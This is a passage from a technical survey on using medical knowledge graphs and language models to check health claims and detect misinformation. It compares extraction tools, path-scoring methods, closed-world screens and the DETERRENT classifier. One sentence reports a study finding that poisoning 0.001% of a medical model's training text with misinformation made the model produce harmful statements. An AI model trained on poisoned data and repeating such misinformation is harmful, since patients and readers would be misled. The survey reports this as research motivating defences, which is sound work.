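KnowLife and SemRep both use the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) to recognise medical terms. UMLS combines hundreds of medical vocabularies, and in 2015 it held 2.9 million concepts with 11.4 million names. Experts have given each concept a type, such as disease or gene, which makes checks like KnowLife's possible.

Even a vocabulary written by experts can cause linking errors. In UMLS, "influenza" is a name for both the disease and the vaccine against it. Kilicoglu and colleagues had to block many such names. By default, SemRep still used the 2006 edition of UMLS, partly because later editions contain more ambiguous names. UMLS also has links between concepts, for example that chronic kidney disease affects the kidney. These help in recognising that two articles are about the same disease, but they do little to show whether ginger cures it.

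Graphs of fact-checks start from the false claims instead. ClaimsKG collected just under 75,000 claims from 13 fact-checking websites, and its last release was in January 2023. CimpleKG, the knowledge base behind CIMPLE Explorer, adds new fact-checks daily. Burel, Mensio and colleagues report in *CimpleKG* that the graph held 203,209 fact-checked claims from 77 organisations in April 2024.

CimpleKG has more than 15 million triples, but many describe the emotion or political leaning of a text rather than medical facts. About 45% of the triples come from older datasets, which include 193,933 news articles from Agence France-Presse. The graph stores a fact-check roughly as (this claim, has rating, not credible), where the claim is a piece of text. A program can therefore recognise a repeated claim. But if a new article says that ginger cures a different cancer, the graph has no medical relations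 that the program could use to check it.

The ratings also lose detail in the graph, because fact-checkers use different scales and Burel and colleagues reduce them to five labels, from "credible" to "not verifiable". A fact-check with no numerical rating can be labelled "not verifiable" even if the fact-checker gave a clear verdict in words. The team also collects each fact-check again from the fact-checker's website to make sure the details are right, and loses 29% of the fact-checks in the process.

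People can also enter facts directly. Experts and non-expert workers together built the graph for HC-COVID, which detects COVID-19 misinformation. This makes sense because doctors' time is expensive and much of the work, such as finding the claims that people are sharing, does not need a doctor. A crowd can also add a fact about a new rumour before any paper mentions it. But the graph's accuracy then depends on how well the experts check the other workers' facts, and the graph grows only while somebody pays or persuades people to contribute.

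The table compares the main resources.

| Resource | Origin | Size | Accuracy | Negative relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowLife | Papers and health websites | 542,689 facts (2015) | 93% correct overall, 81% without interactions and side effects | None among the original 13; four in a later version |
| SemMedDB | PubMed abstracts | About 98 million triples (2019) | 69% correct, 42% of relations found | Yes, such as NEG_TREATS |
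| UMLS | Vocabularies by experts | 2.9 million concepts (2015) | No single figure | Not designed to record failed treatments |
| ClaimsKG | 13 fact-checking websites | Just under 75,000 claims (2023) | Depends on the fact-checkers | Only as ratings of whole claims |
| CimpleKG | 77 fact-checking organisations and older datasets | 203,209 fact-checked claims (2024) | Depends on the fact-checkers | Only as ratings of whole claims |

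### The shortage of negative facts

An open-world checker often needs negative relations to reject false claims, but the original KnowLife has none. Papanikou and colleagues describe a version with 591,171 triples, from which DETERRENT, a detector of health misinformation, takes four negative relations: "does not cause", "does not heal", "does not create risk" and "does not reduce risk for".

SemRep creates negative relations from the wording of a sentence. After finding a triple, it checks for words like "not", "without" or "failure" just before the verb, and for signs of negation near the two terms. "Aspirin does not treat headache" would become (aspirin, NEG_TREATS, headache). The rules make exceptions for phrases such as "not only", which contain a negative word but don't negate the relation. They can't cover every way of expressing doubt. Ernst and colleagues report that their program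 missed the doubt in "It is disputed whether early antibiotic treatment prevents reactive arthritis" because the word "disputed" was too far from the medical terms.

A better extractor would not solve the whole problem, because medical papers seldom report that a folk remedy fails. Somebody would first have to test the remedy in patients, and companies have little reason to pay for a trial of a root that anyone can grow. Researchers also tend to test effects they think are plausible, so they are unlikely to run a trial on whether ginger is 10,000 times more effective than chemotherapy.

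Researchers may not publish a trial in which a remedy fails. When they do, they often report "no significant difference" between the groups. This does not establish that the remedy "does not treat" the condition, because the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. A program that stores every such result as a negative relation would reject some treatments that work.

Laboratory studies, on the other hand, can easily produce positive triples about folk remedies. If a study finds that ginger extract slowed tumour growth in mice, an extractor could reasonably produce (ginger extract, inhibits, tumour growth). A careless checker could then use that triple to support the claim about chemotherapy. A graph built from papers may therefore contain more apparent evidence for a bogus cure than against it.

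The best reason to use expert reviews and fact-checks is that they cover false claims because people believe them. Their verdicts must still be translated into relations carefully. Science Feedback rated the ginger claim "unsupported", which is weaker than saying that ginger does not cure cancer. A relation such as "has not been shown to cure" would fit the verdict better, and a checker could still use it to warn readers about the article.

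### Language models as extractors

A user can give a language model a paper and ask for triples, without writing rules or collecting phrases by hand. In *A retrieval-augmented knowledge mining method with deep thinking LLMs for biomedical research*, GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, extracted a graph with 94,962 nodes and 290,403 relations from research papers. Making such a graph accurate is harder than making it large.

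*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used the open model Qwen3-32B to extract triples from about 350,000 abstracts of papers related to diabetes. The model often reversed relations. For example, it listed stroke as a cause of paradoxical embolism, when it is the embolism, a clot that crosses from the veins to the arteries, that can cause a stroke. It also used relations in ways that don't match their meaning in UMLS. A disease's "finding site" in UMLS is a part of the body, but Qwen3-32B produced (diabetes, has finding site, urban area). It also linked diabetes to mammography, apparently because one abstract mentioned both.

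The model also stored too many relations between the same two things. It listed seven relations between obesity and diabetes, including "part of" and "cause of", but Belova and colleagues accept only "associated with". KnowLife's starting facts, however, include (obesity, creates risk, diabetes), so whether a triple counts as an error depends partly on which relations are available in the graph.

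Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably fix these problems. Belova and colleagues instead trained GraphMERT, a model 400 times smaller than Qwen3-32B, on the same abstracts and 28,533 triples from UMLS, to teach it how UMLS uses each relation. Given a passage, a term and a relation, GraphMERT predicts 20 candidate words or word parts for the other end of the triple. Qwen3-32B then assembles a medical term from these. The program discards the result if the term contains anything outside GraphMERT's candidates or if the triple is too dissimilar to the passage.

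The table shows the share of triples that two language models, acting as judges, accepted as supported by the source text.

| Extractor | Accepted by Qwen3-32B | Accepted by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 49.1% |
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 79.7% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 73.3% |

Belova and colleagues conclude that people should avoid graphs built by language models in fields like medicine. Their results support this much better for Qwen3-32B, which rejected most of its own triples, than for larger models. Grok 4 Fast beat GraphMERT according to one judge and lost according to the other, though it followed the UMLS relations less closely. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, 57% of Grok 4 Fast's triples were valid, against 69% of GraphMERT's. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. Having doctors check a sample would also help, because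 a language model that misunderstands a relation when extracting triples may also misunderstand it when judging them.

GraphMERT makes mistakes of its own. One of its triples lists diabetes as a cause of tuberculosis, but diabetes only raises the risk of the disease, which is caused by a bacterium. Many of its other errors are incomplete or vague terms, such as "twin" instead of "twin pregnancy". Entity linking also remains difficult. Only about 48% of the terms that Qwen3-32B found in the abstracts for GraphMERT could be matched to a UMLS concept, so requiring a match would exclude more than half of them from the graph.

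A fact-checker has to extract information from both the article and the medical sources. *TrumorGPT* (2025) uses a language model to turn health claims and whole articles into small graphs. *TEGRA* (2026) also extracts information from the text under review and combines it with outside knowledge. Errors on the two sides compound. If 80% of the triples from the article and 80% of those in the medical graph are correct, and the errors are independent, both triples in a comparison are correct only 64% of the time.

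## Checking a claim by logic and by paths through a graph

Once a program has turned a claim into a triple, the simplest check is to look the triple up in a graph. *TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025) does this for medical answers written by language models. The tool splits an answer into triples such as (vitamin B12 deficiency, increases, homocysteine levels) and searches for each one in a graph of facts from papers, patents and clinical trials. A claim is supported if the graph contains its triple, contradicted if the graph contains an opposing triple, and unsupported otherwise. An unsupported result could mean that the finding is new, that the claim has no basis, or that the graph has a gap.

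A strict lookup would leave many claims unsupported, so when a lookup fails, TripleCheck finds documents that mention both entities in the claim and has a language model judge whether they support it. It also compares each claim with the documents used to produce the original answer.

Without training on SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, TripleCheck reached an F1 of 0.70 and the best text-only model reached 0.79. But we can learn little about the graph from this comparison, because González and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the documents supported it, whatever the graph contained. The graph was more useful for finding support that the documents lacked, which it did for about 10% of the claims that SciFact marks as unsupported or contradicted. The claim about vitamin B12 was one of these, and it is established medicine.

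### Finding a contradiction with formal logic

A lookup can find an opposing fact only if somebody has stored it. Formal logic can also find conflicts that follow from several stored facts together. Groza (2020), in *Detecting fake news for the new coronavirus*, tried this with description logic, a family of logics that many ontologies use. It treats each concept as a set of things:

| Statement | Meaning |
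|---|---|
| Virus ⊑ ¬Bacteria | No virus is a bacterium |
| Antibiotics ⊑ ∃kills.Bacteria | Every antibiotic kills at least one bacterium |
| Antibiotics ⊑ ∀kills.Virus | Antibiotics kill nothing but viruses |

These three statements cannot all be true if any antibiotics exist. An antibiotic would kill some bacterium, and everything it kills would be a virus, so that bacterium would be a virus, which the first statement rules out. Programs called reasoners find such conflicts automatically. If the first two statements come from a trusted source and the third from a website, the website is probably wrong.

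The result depends heavily on how the claim is translated into logic. People who believe that antibiotics work against COVID-19 think that antibiotics kill viruses, not that they kill *only* viruses. This weaker claim doesn't conflict with the two trusted statements, because an antibiotic could kill both bacteria and viruses. To reject it, the reasoner would need another trusted statement, for example that antibiotics kill only bacteria.

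Groza also works through the claim that COVID-19 can affect only the elderly. The trusted statement against it is that COVID-19 can affect anyone. In Groza's translation, these become:

1. Covid-19 ⊑ ∀affects.Elderly (the claim)
2. Covid-19 ⊑ ∀affects.Person (the trusted statement)

Surprisingly, there is no conflict yet. A disease that affects nobody but the elderly also affects nobody but persons. Groza therefore adds a patient and a definition:

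3. COVID-19 affects Jon.
4. Jon is 40.
5. Elderly people are over 65.

Statements 1 and 3 imply that Jon is elderly, and statements 4 and 5 imply that he is not. The reasoner reports the conflict and can list the statements that caused it. The conflict does not depend on the trusted statement, and one middle-aged patient is enough to refute the claim.

Groza made these translations by hand. To automate the process, he used FRED, a program that turns English sentences into logic. FRED translates the claim and the trusted statement, the system merges the two results, and a reasoner called Racer checks them for conflict. Groza had to add a rule for the word "only" and a statement that the person in the trusted sentence was not elderly before this worked for the claim about the elderly. Other kinds of wording would need their own rules.

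FRED also made some odd mistakes. It translated a sentence about hand dryers killing the coronavirus into a statement that the hand dryers were the coronavirus, and it linked the vitamin in "You should take vitamin C" to a singer called Vitamin C. A current language model would probably avoid these errors, but translating by hand can also introduce errors. Groza's argument against the claim that 5G networks spread COVID-19 starts from the fact that viruses cannot travel on mobile networks. To conclude that they cannot spread that way, the argument needs a rule that whatever spreads also travels, but the paper gives the reverse rule, that whatever travels also spreads.

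The trusted statements can be a problem too. Groza's table pairs the claim that raw ginger counters the coronavirus with the statement that there is no evidence that *garlic* protects people. Even if the statement were about ginger, it would not contradict the claim, since a remedy can work before anyone has evidence for it. Another statement in the table, that no food cures or prevents disease, would refute the ginger claim if the reasoner also had the fact that ginger is a food. A single broad rule like this can replace thousands of negative relations, but this one is false, since citrus fruit cures scurvy, and a checker that relied on it would reject some true claims.

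Groza described the work as preliminary and reported no accuracy figures. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) support the general idea in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. They argue that consistency tests suit the field because professional fact-checkers also compare a claim with a web of accepted sources.

### Scoring the path between two things

If a reasoner finds no conflict, it has nothing more to say about the claim. A path method can still give a score, based on how closely the graph connects the claim's subject and object. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, tested this on a graph of 3 million nodes and about 23 million links from the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. For a path through the nodes v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, the score is

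W = 1 / (1 + log k(v₂) + … + log k(vₙ₋₁))

Here k(v) is the number of links that node v has. The sum covers only the nodes between the two ends, so a direct link scores 1. The claim gets the score of its best path.

Longer paths score lower because they add more terms to the sum. General nodes also lower the score, because they connect things that have little to do with each other. Two people linked by the node "United States" may have nothing else in common, whereas two people linked by a small research group probably know each other. For the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, the best path ran through general nodes such as Canada, so the score was low.

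Here is a calculation for ginger and cancer, with made-up numbers of links and natural logarithms:

| Path | Links of the nodes in between | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ginger – 6-shogaol – cancer | 5 | 1 / (1 + 1.61) = 0.38 |
| ginger – inflammation – cancer | 2,000 | 1 / (1 + 7.60) = 0.12 |
| ginger – nausea – chemotherapy – cancer | 200 and 500 | 1 / (1 + 5.30 + 6.21) = 0.08 |

The claim would score 0.38 because of a compound that researchers have tested on cancer cells in dishes. The score would be the same for claims that ginger cures cancer, causes cancer or has no effect on it, because the method ignores the relation. Ciampaglia and colleagues acknowledge that the method can check only very simple relations, such as "is a", and cannot handle negation.

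This did not matter much in their tests, where the true and false statements in each set used the same relation. The program had to tell, for example, that Rome is the capital of Italy and not of India. The team first deleted the direct links for the true statements, so the program had to rely on indirect paths. The AUC was 0.95 for films and their directors, 0.98 for US presidents and their wives, 0.95 for countries and their capitals, but only 0.61 for US states and their capitals. In a harder test, on statements about people's degrees and universities, the scores correlated only weakly with human judgements (rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.09). None of the tests used medical claims, which often differ only in the relation.

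### FAITH: paths that take the relation into account

FAITH applies the path method to medicine and compares the relations on the path with the relation in the claim. Zhou, Huang and colleagues designed it to check answers from language models (*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, 2025). GPT-4o first extracts triples from the answer, using five examples from clinicians as a guide. Over several rounds of prompts, it adds claims it missed and removes ones it invented. FAITH then matches the terms to concepts in UMLS, the large medical vocabulary that KnowLife and SemRep also use, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" lead to the same node. If it cannot match a term, it marks the claim as unverifiable and leaves it out. For each remaining claim, it finds the shortest path between the two terms' nodes.

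A path with k nodes, e₁ to eₖ, has k − 1 relations, r₁ to rₖ₋₁. If the claim's relation is r, the score is

W = S / [ Σ e^(α·PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r) + 1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r) ]

The sum runs over the nodes between the two ends.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The average similarity in meaning between r and the relations on the path, from −1 to 1 |
| PR(eᵢ) | The node's PageRank, which is high if many well-connected nodes link to it |
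| α | A constant, set to 100, that controls how strongly central nodes lower the score |
| u(rᵢ, r) | How closely a relation on the path is associated with r in the graph; higher means closer |

Suppose a claim says that a drug treats a disease, and the shortest path has one node in between. The two relations on the path have similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to "treats", so S is 0.6. Let their u values be 0.9 and 0.5, and the middle node's PageRank 0.001. The score is then

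W = 0.6 / (e^0.1 / 0.9 + 1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.6 / 3.23 ≈ 0.19

With a much more central node, with a PageRank of 0.01, the score falls to about 0.12. FAITH rates the whole answer by averaging the scores of all its claims. It also keeps the individual scores, which matters because one dangerous error can barely change the average.

Zhou and colleagues interpret negative scores as contradictions. A score can be negative only if S is negative, and S probably does not reliably turn negative when a claim contradicts the graph. Programs usually compute such similarities from the contexts in which words occur, and "treats" and "does not treat" occur in similar contexts.

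To compare FAITH with expert opinion, Zhou and colleagues had 20 British clinicians rate answers to 16 medical exam questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, the open model Llama 3.1 and the official solutions. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, which means they account for about half of the variation in the ratings. This was the highest correlation of any method in the test. BLEU-4, which counts the phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.081. The sample had at most 48 different answers, so FAITH's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8.

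In three separate tests, Zhou and colleagues also deleted a random 20% of the graph's links, deleted a random 20% of its nodes, or added 20% more links at random. Deleting nodes and adding false links both made FAITH worse. They don't report the same for deleting links, probably because UMLS often has another route between two concepts. False links do more harm to a method that looks for the shortest path, because each one can create a shortcut between many pairs of nodes.

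An extra 20% of false links is not an extreme test, since about 31% of SemRep's triples were wrong even under lenient scoring. Real errors may also be worse than random ones, because a missed "not" supports the claim that the source denies.

### A screen that rejects whatever is missing

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, built a stricter checker that screens a language model's output against a graph. They built it because they had found that replacing just 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation made the model more likely to produce harmful statements.

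GPT-4 extracts triples from a passage. Another model, MedCPT, finds the closest terms and relations in the graph, so "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If an exact match exists, the program ignores the looser ones. Under the closed-world assumption, it accepts a triple if the graph contains it and otherwise counts it as false. The graph has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples, and is a reduced version of BIOS, which its makers compiled automatically from medical papers.

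Negative statements need special treatment because the matching program tended to confuse them with positive ones. For "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the screen removes the negation and looks up (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke). The graph doesn't contain this fact, so the screen judges the positive statement false and the original statement true, which is correct. But if the graph lacked the fact that a drug treats an illness, the screen would accept the false claim that the drug doesn't treat it.

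Alber and colleagues tested the screen on passages written by language models. It caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, with a precision of 80.3% and an F1 of 85.7%. These scores owe a lot to the mix of passages. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, which, combined with the other figures, implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 of about 83%.

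If 100 of 1,000 articles contained a false claim, a screen with the same error rates would catch 92 of those 100 but also flag about 510 of the 900 sound articles. Its F1 would be about 26% and its precision about 15%, with so many false alarms that an editor would soon stop reading the warnings.

Mistakes in extraction explain only a small part of the errors. The F1 for single triples was 99.3% when the triples were taken directly from the graph and some were randomly altered to make them false. It was 80.5% when GPT-4 extracted the triples from real passages, and manual extraction raised this only to 83.3%. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from true facts that the graph lacks or expresses differently.

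Alber and colleagues also tried UMLS in place of BIOS and found that it captured only about 11% of the true relations. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The F1 for passages fell to 81.8%, slightly worse than flagging every passage. FAITH did much better with UMLS, perhaps because it doesn't need the graph to contain the exact fact, as the screen does. It can get a good correlation as long as correct claims tend to have better paths than incorrect ones. The two teams may also have used different parts of UMLS, since Zhou and colleagues count more than 23 million relations in their version.

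### From model output to news

FAITH's main tests and the test of Alber's screen both used text written by language models. Results for news could be quite different. Exam answers deal with established medicine, which graphs contain, but news stories often report findings that are a day old, which no graph contains yet. A closed-world screen would therefore reject a report of a real breakthrough as readily as an announcement of a bogus cure.

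Journalists, like HealthNewsReview.org's reviewers, also repeat false claims to correct them. A program that extracts such a claim without its context would flag the article that debunks it. Model answers to exam questions contain fewer claims of this kind.

Zhou and colleagues did run some tests closer to news. On summaries of 115 clinical trials, FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with expert judgements, though language models had written these summaries too. They also scored single claims from two fact-checking datasets, 750 from HealthFC and 300 from BEAR-FACT, and true claims tended to score higher than false ones in both. This is encouraging, but they report distributions of scores, not the accuracy of verdicts. To use FAITH as a detector, someone would still have to choose a threshold and count the errors on whole articles.

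### Why a missing link is not a refutation

A link may be missing because the claim is false, but also because nobody has studied the question, the extraction program missed the sentence that reports the answer, or the fact is stored under another name.

How much a missing link reveals depends on how complete the graph is. Let c be the share of true facts that the graph contains, and q the share of incoming claims that are false. If the graph contains no false claims, the chance that a missing claim is false is

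P(false | missing) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c))

| Share of true facts in the graph | If half of all claims are false | If one in ten is false |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (UMLS in Alber's test) | 53% | 11% |
| 42% (SemRep's recall under lenient scoring) | 63% | 16% |
| 95% | 95% | 69% |

A missing link is almost no evidence that a claim is false at the coverage Alber and colleagues found in UMLS. At 95% coverage it is a good reason for suspicion, but if only one claim in ten is false, nearly a third of the claims missing from the graph are still true. A closed-world checker may therefore be reasonable in a narrow field with a nearly complete list, such as the approved uses of licensed drugs, but it is a poor choice for health news in general.

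The share of claims that a system cannot check varies widely with the graph. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, extracted claims from answers by medical language models and checked whether a graph contained both entities in each claim. DRKG, a graph for finding new uses for drugs, covered 62.7% of the pairs, while BioPortal, a large collection of medical ontologies, covered 94.2%. Even a covered pair may be impossible to check, because the graph can contain both entities without the relation between them.

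Zhou and colleagues don't say what share of claims FAITH marked as unverifiable, but it could be large. In the abstracts for GraphMERT, only about 48% of the extracted terms matched a UMLS concept. If a claim needs two terms to match and the matches are independent, both would match in only about 23% of claims. Exam answers probably do better, because common terms match more easily. Since FAITH drops unverifiable claims from the average, an answer with one correct claim and nine unmatched ones could get a good score.

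Gaps in a graph can also cause wrong verdicts. MedRAGChecker compares each claim with documents and then adjusts the result with a score from the graph. For answers by one model, Meditron3-8B, adding DRKG raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%, while adding BioPortal raised it to 15.7%. Ji and colleagues attribute the larger increase with DRKG to false contradictions caused by its gaps. This explanation is plausible, but DRKG lowered the share for another model, Med-Qwen2-7B, from 20.7% to 10.4%. The scoring method also differs between the two graphs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

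Ji and colleagues' solution is to use the graph's score only when it strongly conflicts with the documents, meaning that the score is below 0.3 and the documents give the claim a probability above 0.7. For example, the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections got a probability of 0.93 from documents that didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous reaction. The graph's score was 0.05 and the combined score was 0.18, so the system rejected the claim. With BioPortal, this rule reduced Meditron3-8B's share of contradicted claims to 13.5%. The rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because a low score can reflect either a known danger, as in the aspirin example, or merely the lack of any known connection.

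### Filling the gaps, or working around them

One remedy is to add more facts to the graph. In *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) used language models and other programs to extract facts from Wikipedia articles, then added them to a general graph. In samples of 100, experts judged 86% to 89% of the new facts correct. The researchers then used ten path methods to check claims against the graph with and without the new facts. One method's AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on one dataset but by only 0.02 on another.

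The extra facts mostly raised the scores of true claims and had less effect on false ones. Qudus and colleagues expected this because texts contain few negative facts. For health news, adding such facts should therefore reduce false alarms but do little to refute claims about bogus cures.

Adding links also introduces errors. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a system that adds a missing link only if it finds text to support it. Between 24% and 50% of the links it rejected were correct. This loss hardly mattered for answering questions, because 95% to 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any added link without such support. It is a bigger problem for fact-checking, because the missing link is often the claim being checked.

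The same choice between the two assumptions arises when language models judge claims from documents. *When Verification Fails* (2026), which includes claims about clinical trials, states both assumptions as instructions to a model. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine how the model judges a claim that nobody has studied.

It is also possible to find evidence against a claim without any negative relations. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) uses the way relations constrain one another. If a graph records that Mary is John's sister, John is almost certainly not her father. The program learns such patterns by counting which relations occur between the two ends of each kind of path. It then scores a claimed relation p, given a path π, as

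score = P(p | π) / (1 − P(none | π))

P(none | π) is the share of cases in which the graph stores no relation between the two ends of the path. Dividing by 1 − P(none | π) prevents missing relations from counting against the claim. Suppose that for one kind of path between a drug and a disease, the graph stores no relation in 80% of cases, "treats" in 15% and "causes" in 1%. The score is then 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 for "treats" and 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 for "causes". Without the division, "treats" would score only 0.15 and look doubtful.

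*Less but Sufficient* tested this on family relations, which follow strict rules, while medical relations have more exceptions. The method also needs a path between the two things a claim links, so it cannot check claims about a remedy that isn't in the graph.

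## Whether a graph makes a text classifier more accurate

Several teams have fed information from a graph into a text classifier instead of checking claims one at a time. If medical facts help, the combined system should make fewer mistakes than the same classifier without the graph.

*DETERRENT* (Cui, Seo and colleagues, 2020), one of the first such systems for health news, combines a text classifier with KnowLife, the graph of facts from research papers and health websites.

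### How DETERRENT combines text and graph

The program finds the KnowLife entities that an article mentions, adds the article to the graph as a node, and connects it to each of these entities by a link called "has". Ten kinds of medical relation connect the entities to one another. Six are positive, such as "heals" and "causes", and four are negative, such as "does not heal".

A graph neural network then describes every node, articles included, by a list of 128 numbers. It updates each list by collecting "messages" from the nodes linked to it:

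new hᵢ = σ( Σᵣ Σⱼ αᵢⱼʳ Wᵣ hⱼ )

hⱼ is the list of numbers for a neighbouring node j. The sums run over every kind of relation r and every neighbour that r links to node i. Wᵣ is a grid of weights that the network learns separately for each kind of relation, so a neighbour contributes differently through "heals" than through "does not heal". αᵢⱼʳ is the neighbour's share of attention. The shares of all neighbours with the same relation add up to 1, and training gives larger shares to neighbours that help classify the articles. σ is a function that shrinks negative numbers. Each node also has a link to itself, so it keeps some of its earlier information.

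After one round of updates, an article's node reflects only which entities the article mentions. After a second round, it also reflects the medical facts about those entities, and a third round adds facts one link further away. Three rounds worked best, with an F1 of 0.847 on diabetes articles and 0.931 on cancer articles, compared with 0.799 and 0.913 after one round.

Messages can also make two entities look more alike than they are. In an example from Cui and colleagues, the graph records that calcitriol, a form of vitamin D, and Actonel, an osteoporosis drug, both heal calcium deficiency. Calcitriol also relieves hypocalcaemia, a low level of calcium in the blood, so the network might treat Actonel as a remedy for that too. But the graph contains the negative triple (Actonel, does not heal, hypocalcaemia). To make use of such triples, the program computes a matching score m for each pair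 of linked entities and adds a penalty during training:

penalty = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(m₊ − m₋))) )

m₊ is the score of a pair with a positive relation, and m₋ is the score of a pair with a negative one. If m₊ is 2.0 and m₋ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.20. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.70. Training lowers the total penalty, which pushes the scores of positive pairs above those of negative pairs.

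Alongside the graph, a text encoder reads the article's words in both directions and produces a list of numbers sₜ for each word in its context. The program combines these into one list for the whole article:

c = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + …

The weights β add up to 1 and determine how much each word counts. An ordinary classifier of this type computes them by comparing each word with g, a list of numbers that is the same for every article. DETERRENT replaces g with

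g′ = γg + (1 − γ)Wh

where h is the list of numbers for the article's node in the graph, W is another grid of learned weights, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. If γ is 1, the graph drops out and DETERRENT becomes a plain text classifier.

Suppose only two words in an article matter, "miracle" and "ginger", and g scores them 2 and 0. From g alone, "miracle" gets e² / (e² + 1), or 88%, of the weight. If the graph's part scores them 0 and 2, and γ is 0.5, both words have a combined score of 1 and each gets half of the weight.

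DETERRENT computes its verdict from c alone. The graph can change which words influence that verdict, but the program never compares the article's claims with the stored facts. An article saying that ginger cures cancer gets the same "has" links as one saying that it does not, so only the text encoder can distinguish them.

### DETERRENT's scores

Cui and colleagues collected articles from 2014 to 2019. The diabetes set has 608 false articles and 1,661 true ones, and the cancer set has 1,476 false and 4,623 true. They trained each system on a random 75% of the articles, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of five runs.

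Cui and colleagues compared DETERRENT with seven other systems. KG-Miner extracts triples from an article and scores them by paths in the graph. TransE gives each entity a position and treats each relation as a shift from one position to another. CSI and dEFEND normally use readers' comments as well as the text, but the datasets had no comments, so the team removed the part of each system that processes them.

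| System | Input | F1, diabetes | F1, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Miner | Graph | 0.583 | 0.649 |
| TransE | Graph | 0.496 | 0.720 |
| text-CNN | Text | 0.517 | 0.704 |
| CSI without comments | Text | 0.730 | 0.803 |
| dEFEND without comments | Text | 0.788 | 0.752 |
| GUpdater | Text and graph | 0.769 | 0.801 |
| HGAT | Text and graph | 0.800 | 0.728 |
| DETERRENT | Text and graph | 0.847 | 0.931 |

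DETERRENT, which uses both text and a graph, beat the best text-only system by about 6 percentage points on diabetes and 13 on cancer. The systems that used only the graph did much worse. Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to KG-Miner's extraction tool, because it makes more mistakes on long sentences. But GUpdater and HGAT also used both text and graph, and neither clearly beat the best text-only system on either disease. So adding a graph doesn't guarantee a gain, and a lot depends on how the system uses it.

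DETERRENT's lead on diabetes is also smaller when measured by accuracy. It classified 92.1% of the articles correctly and dEFEND 91.0%, a difference of about six articles in a test set of 567.

The most encouraging result for the graph comes from a test on titles alone. The text-only systems did considerably worse on titles than on full articles, while DETERRENT's F1 fell only slightly. One would expect background knowledge to help most with titles, because they contain few words but often name a remedy and a disease.

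### Other explanations for the gain

The true articles came from seven outlets with a good reputation: Healthline, ScienceDaily, the US National Institutes of Health, Medical News Today, Mayo Clinic, Cleveland Clinic and WebMD. The false ones came from the fact-checking site Snopes and from Hoaxy, a tool for tracking unreliable stories online. Because Cui and colleagues split the articles at random, the same seven outlets supplied the true articles for both training and testing. A program could do well by recognising their house styles. (It would also have to accept everything from WebMD, whose average story in FakeHealth fell below the cut-off for real news.)

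The graph may make this problem worse because some of KnowLife's facts come from health websites, including that of Mayo Clinic, one of the seven outlets. KnowLife may therefore cover the entities in the true articles unusually well, and the network could learn to recognise well-covered articles without learning which claims are true.

House style can't be the whole explanation, because the text-only systems could use it too. Those systems may have been weak. All of them predate the use of transformers for this task. Text-CNN classified 75.7% of the diabetes articles correctly, while labeling every article true would have been correct for 73%.

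Text classifiers can do far better on similar data. *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (Sikosana, 2026) tested nine text-only systems on COVID19-FNIR, a set of 7,249 short texts in which the false items come from fact-checkers and the true ones from news publishers' verified accounts. All nine had a macro F1 of at least 0.985. A linear support vector machine, which gives each word a weight like logistic regression does, reached 0.997. Sikosana suspects that the different sources make the two classes easy to separate. DETERRENT's articles are longer and cover other diseases, so this is only a loose comparison, but a well-tuned text classifier could plausibly match DETERRENT on DETERRENT's data.

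Cui and colleagues could have settled much of this by reporting the score of DETERRENT's text encoder without the graph. They did run that test, but they called the results "far from satisfactory" and left them out. A low score could mean that the graph adds a great deal, or that the encoder was poor to begin with. They do report three versions with other parts removed:

| Version | F1, diabetes | F1, cancer |
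|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.847 | 0.931 |
| No penalty for negative relations | 0.815 | 0.910 |
| Graph information added at the end, without steering attention | 0.797 | 0.843 |
| Kinds of relation ignored | 0.755 | 0.770 |
| Text encoder alone | Not reported | Not reported |

The largest drop comes from ignoring the kinds of relation, which suggests that the medical content of the links matters. But a network that ignores them probably also can't distinguish "has" links, which show what an article mentions, from the medical links in KnowLife. The drop may come from mixing up the two kinds of link instead of from losing medical facts.

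### Small gains on the Constraint benchmark

Constraint, a benchmark from a 2021 competition, makes it possible to compare many more systems. It contains 10,700 social media posts and news items about COVID-19, of which 52% are real. The real items come from reputable sources and the false ones from fact-checkers such as PolitiFact, so it has the same weakness as DETERRENT's data. The official test set has 2,140 items.

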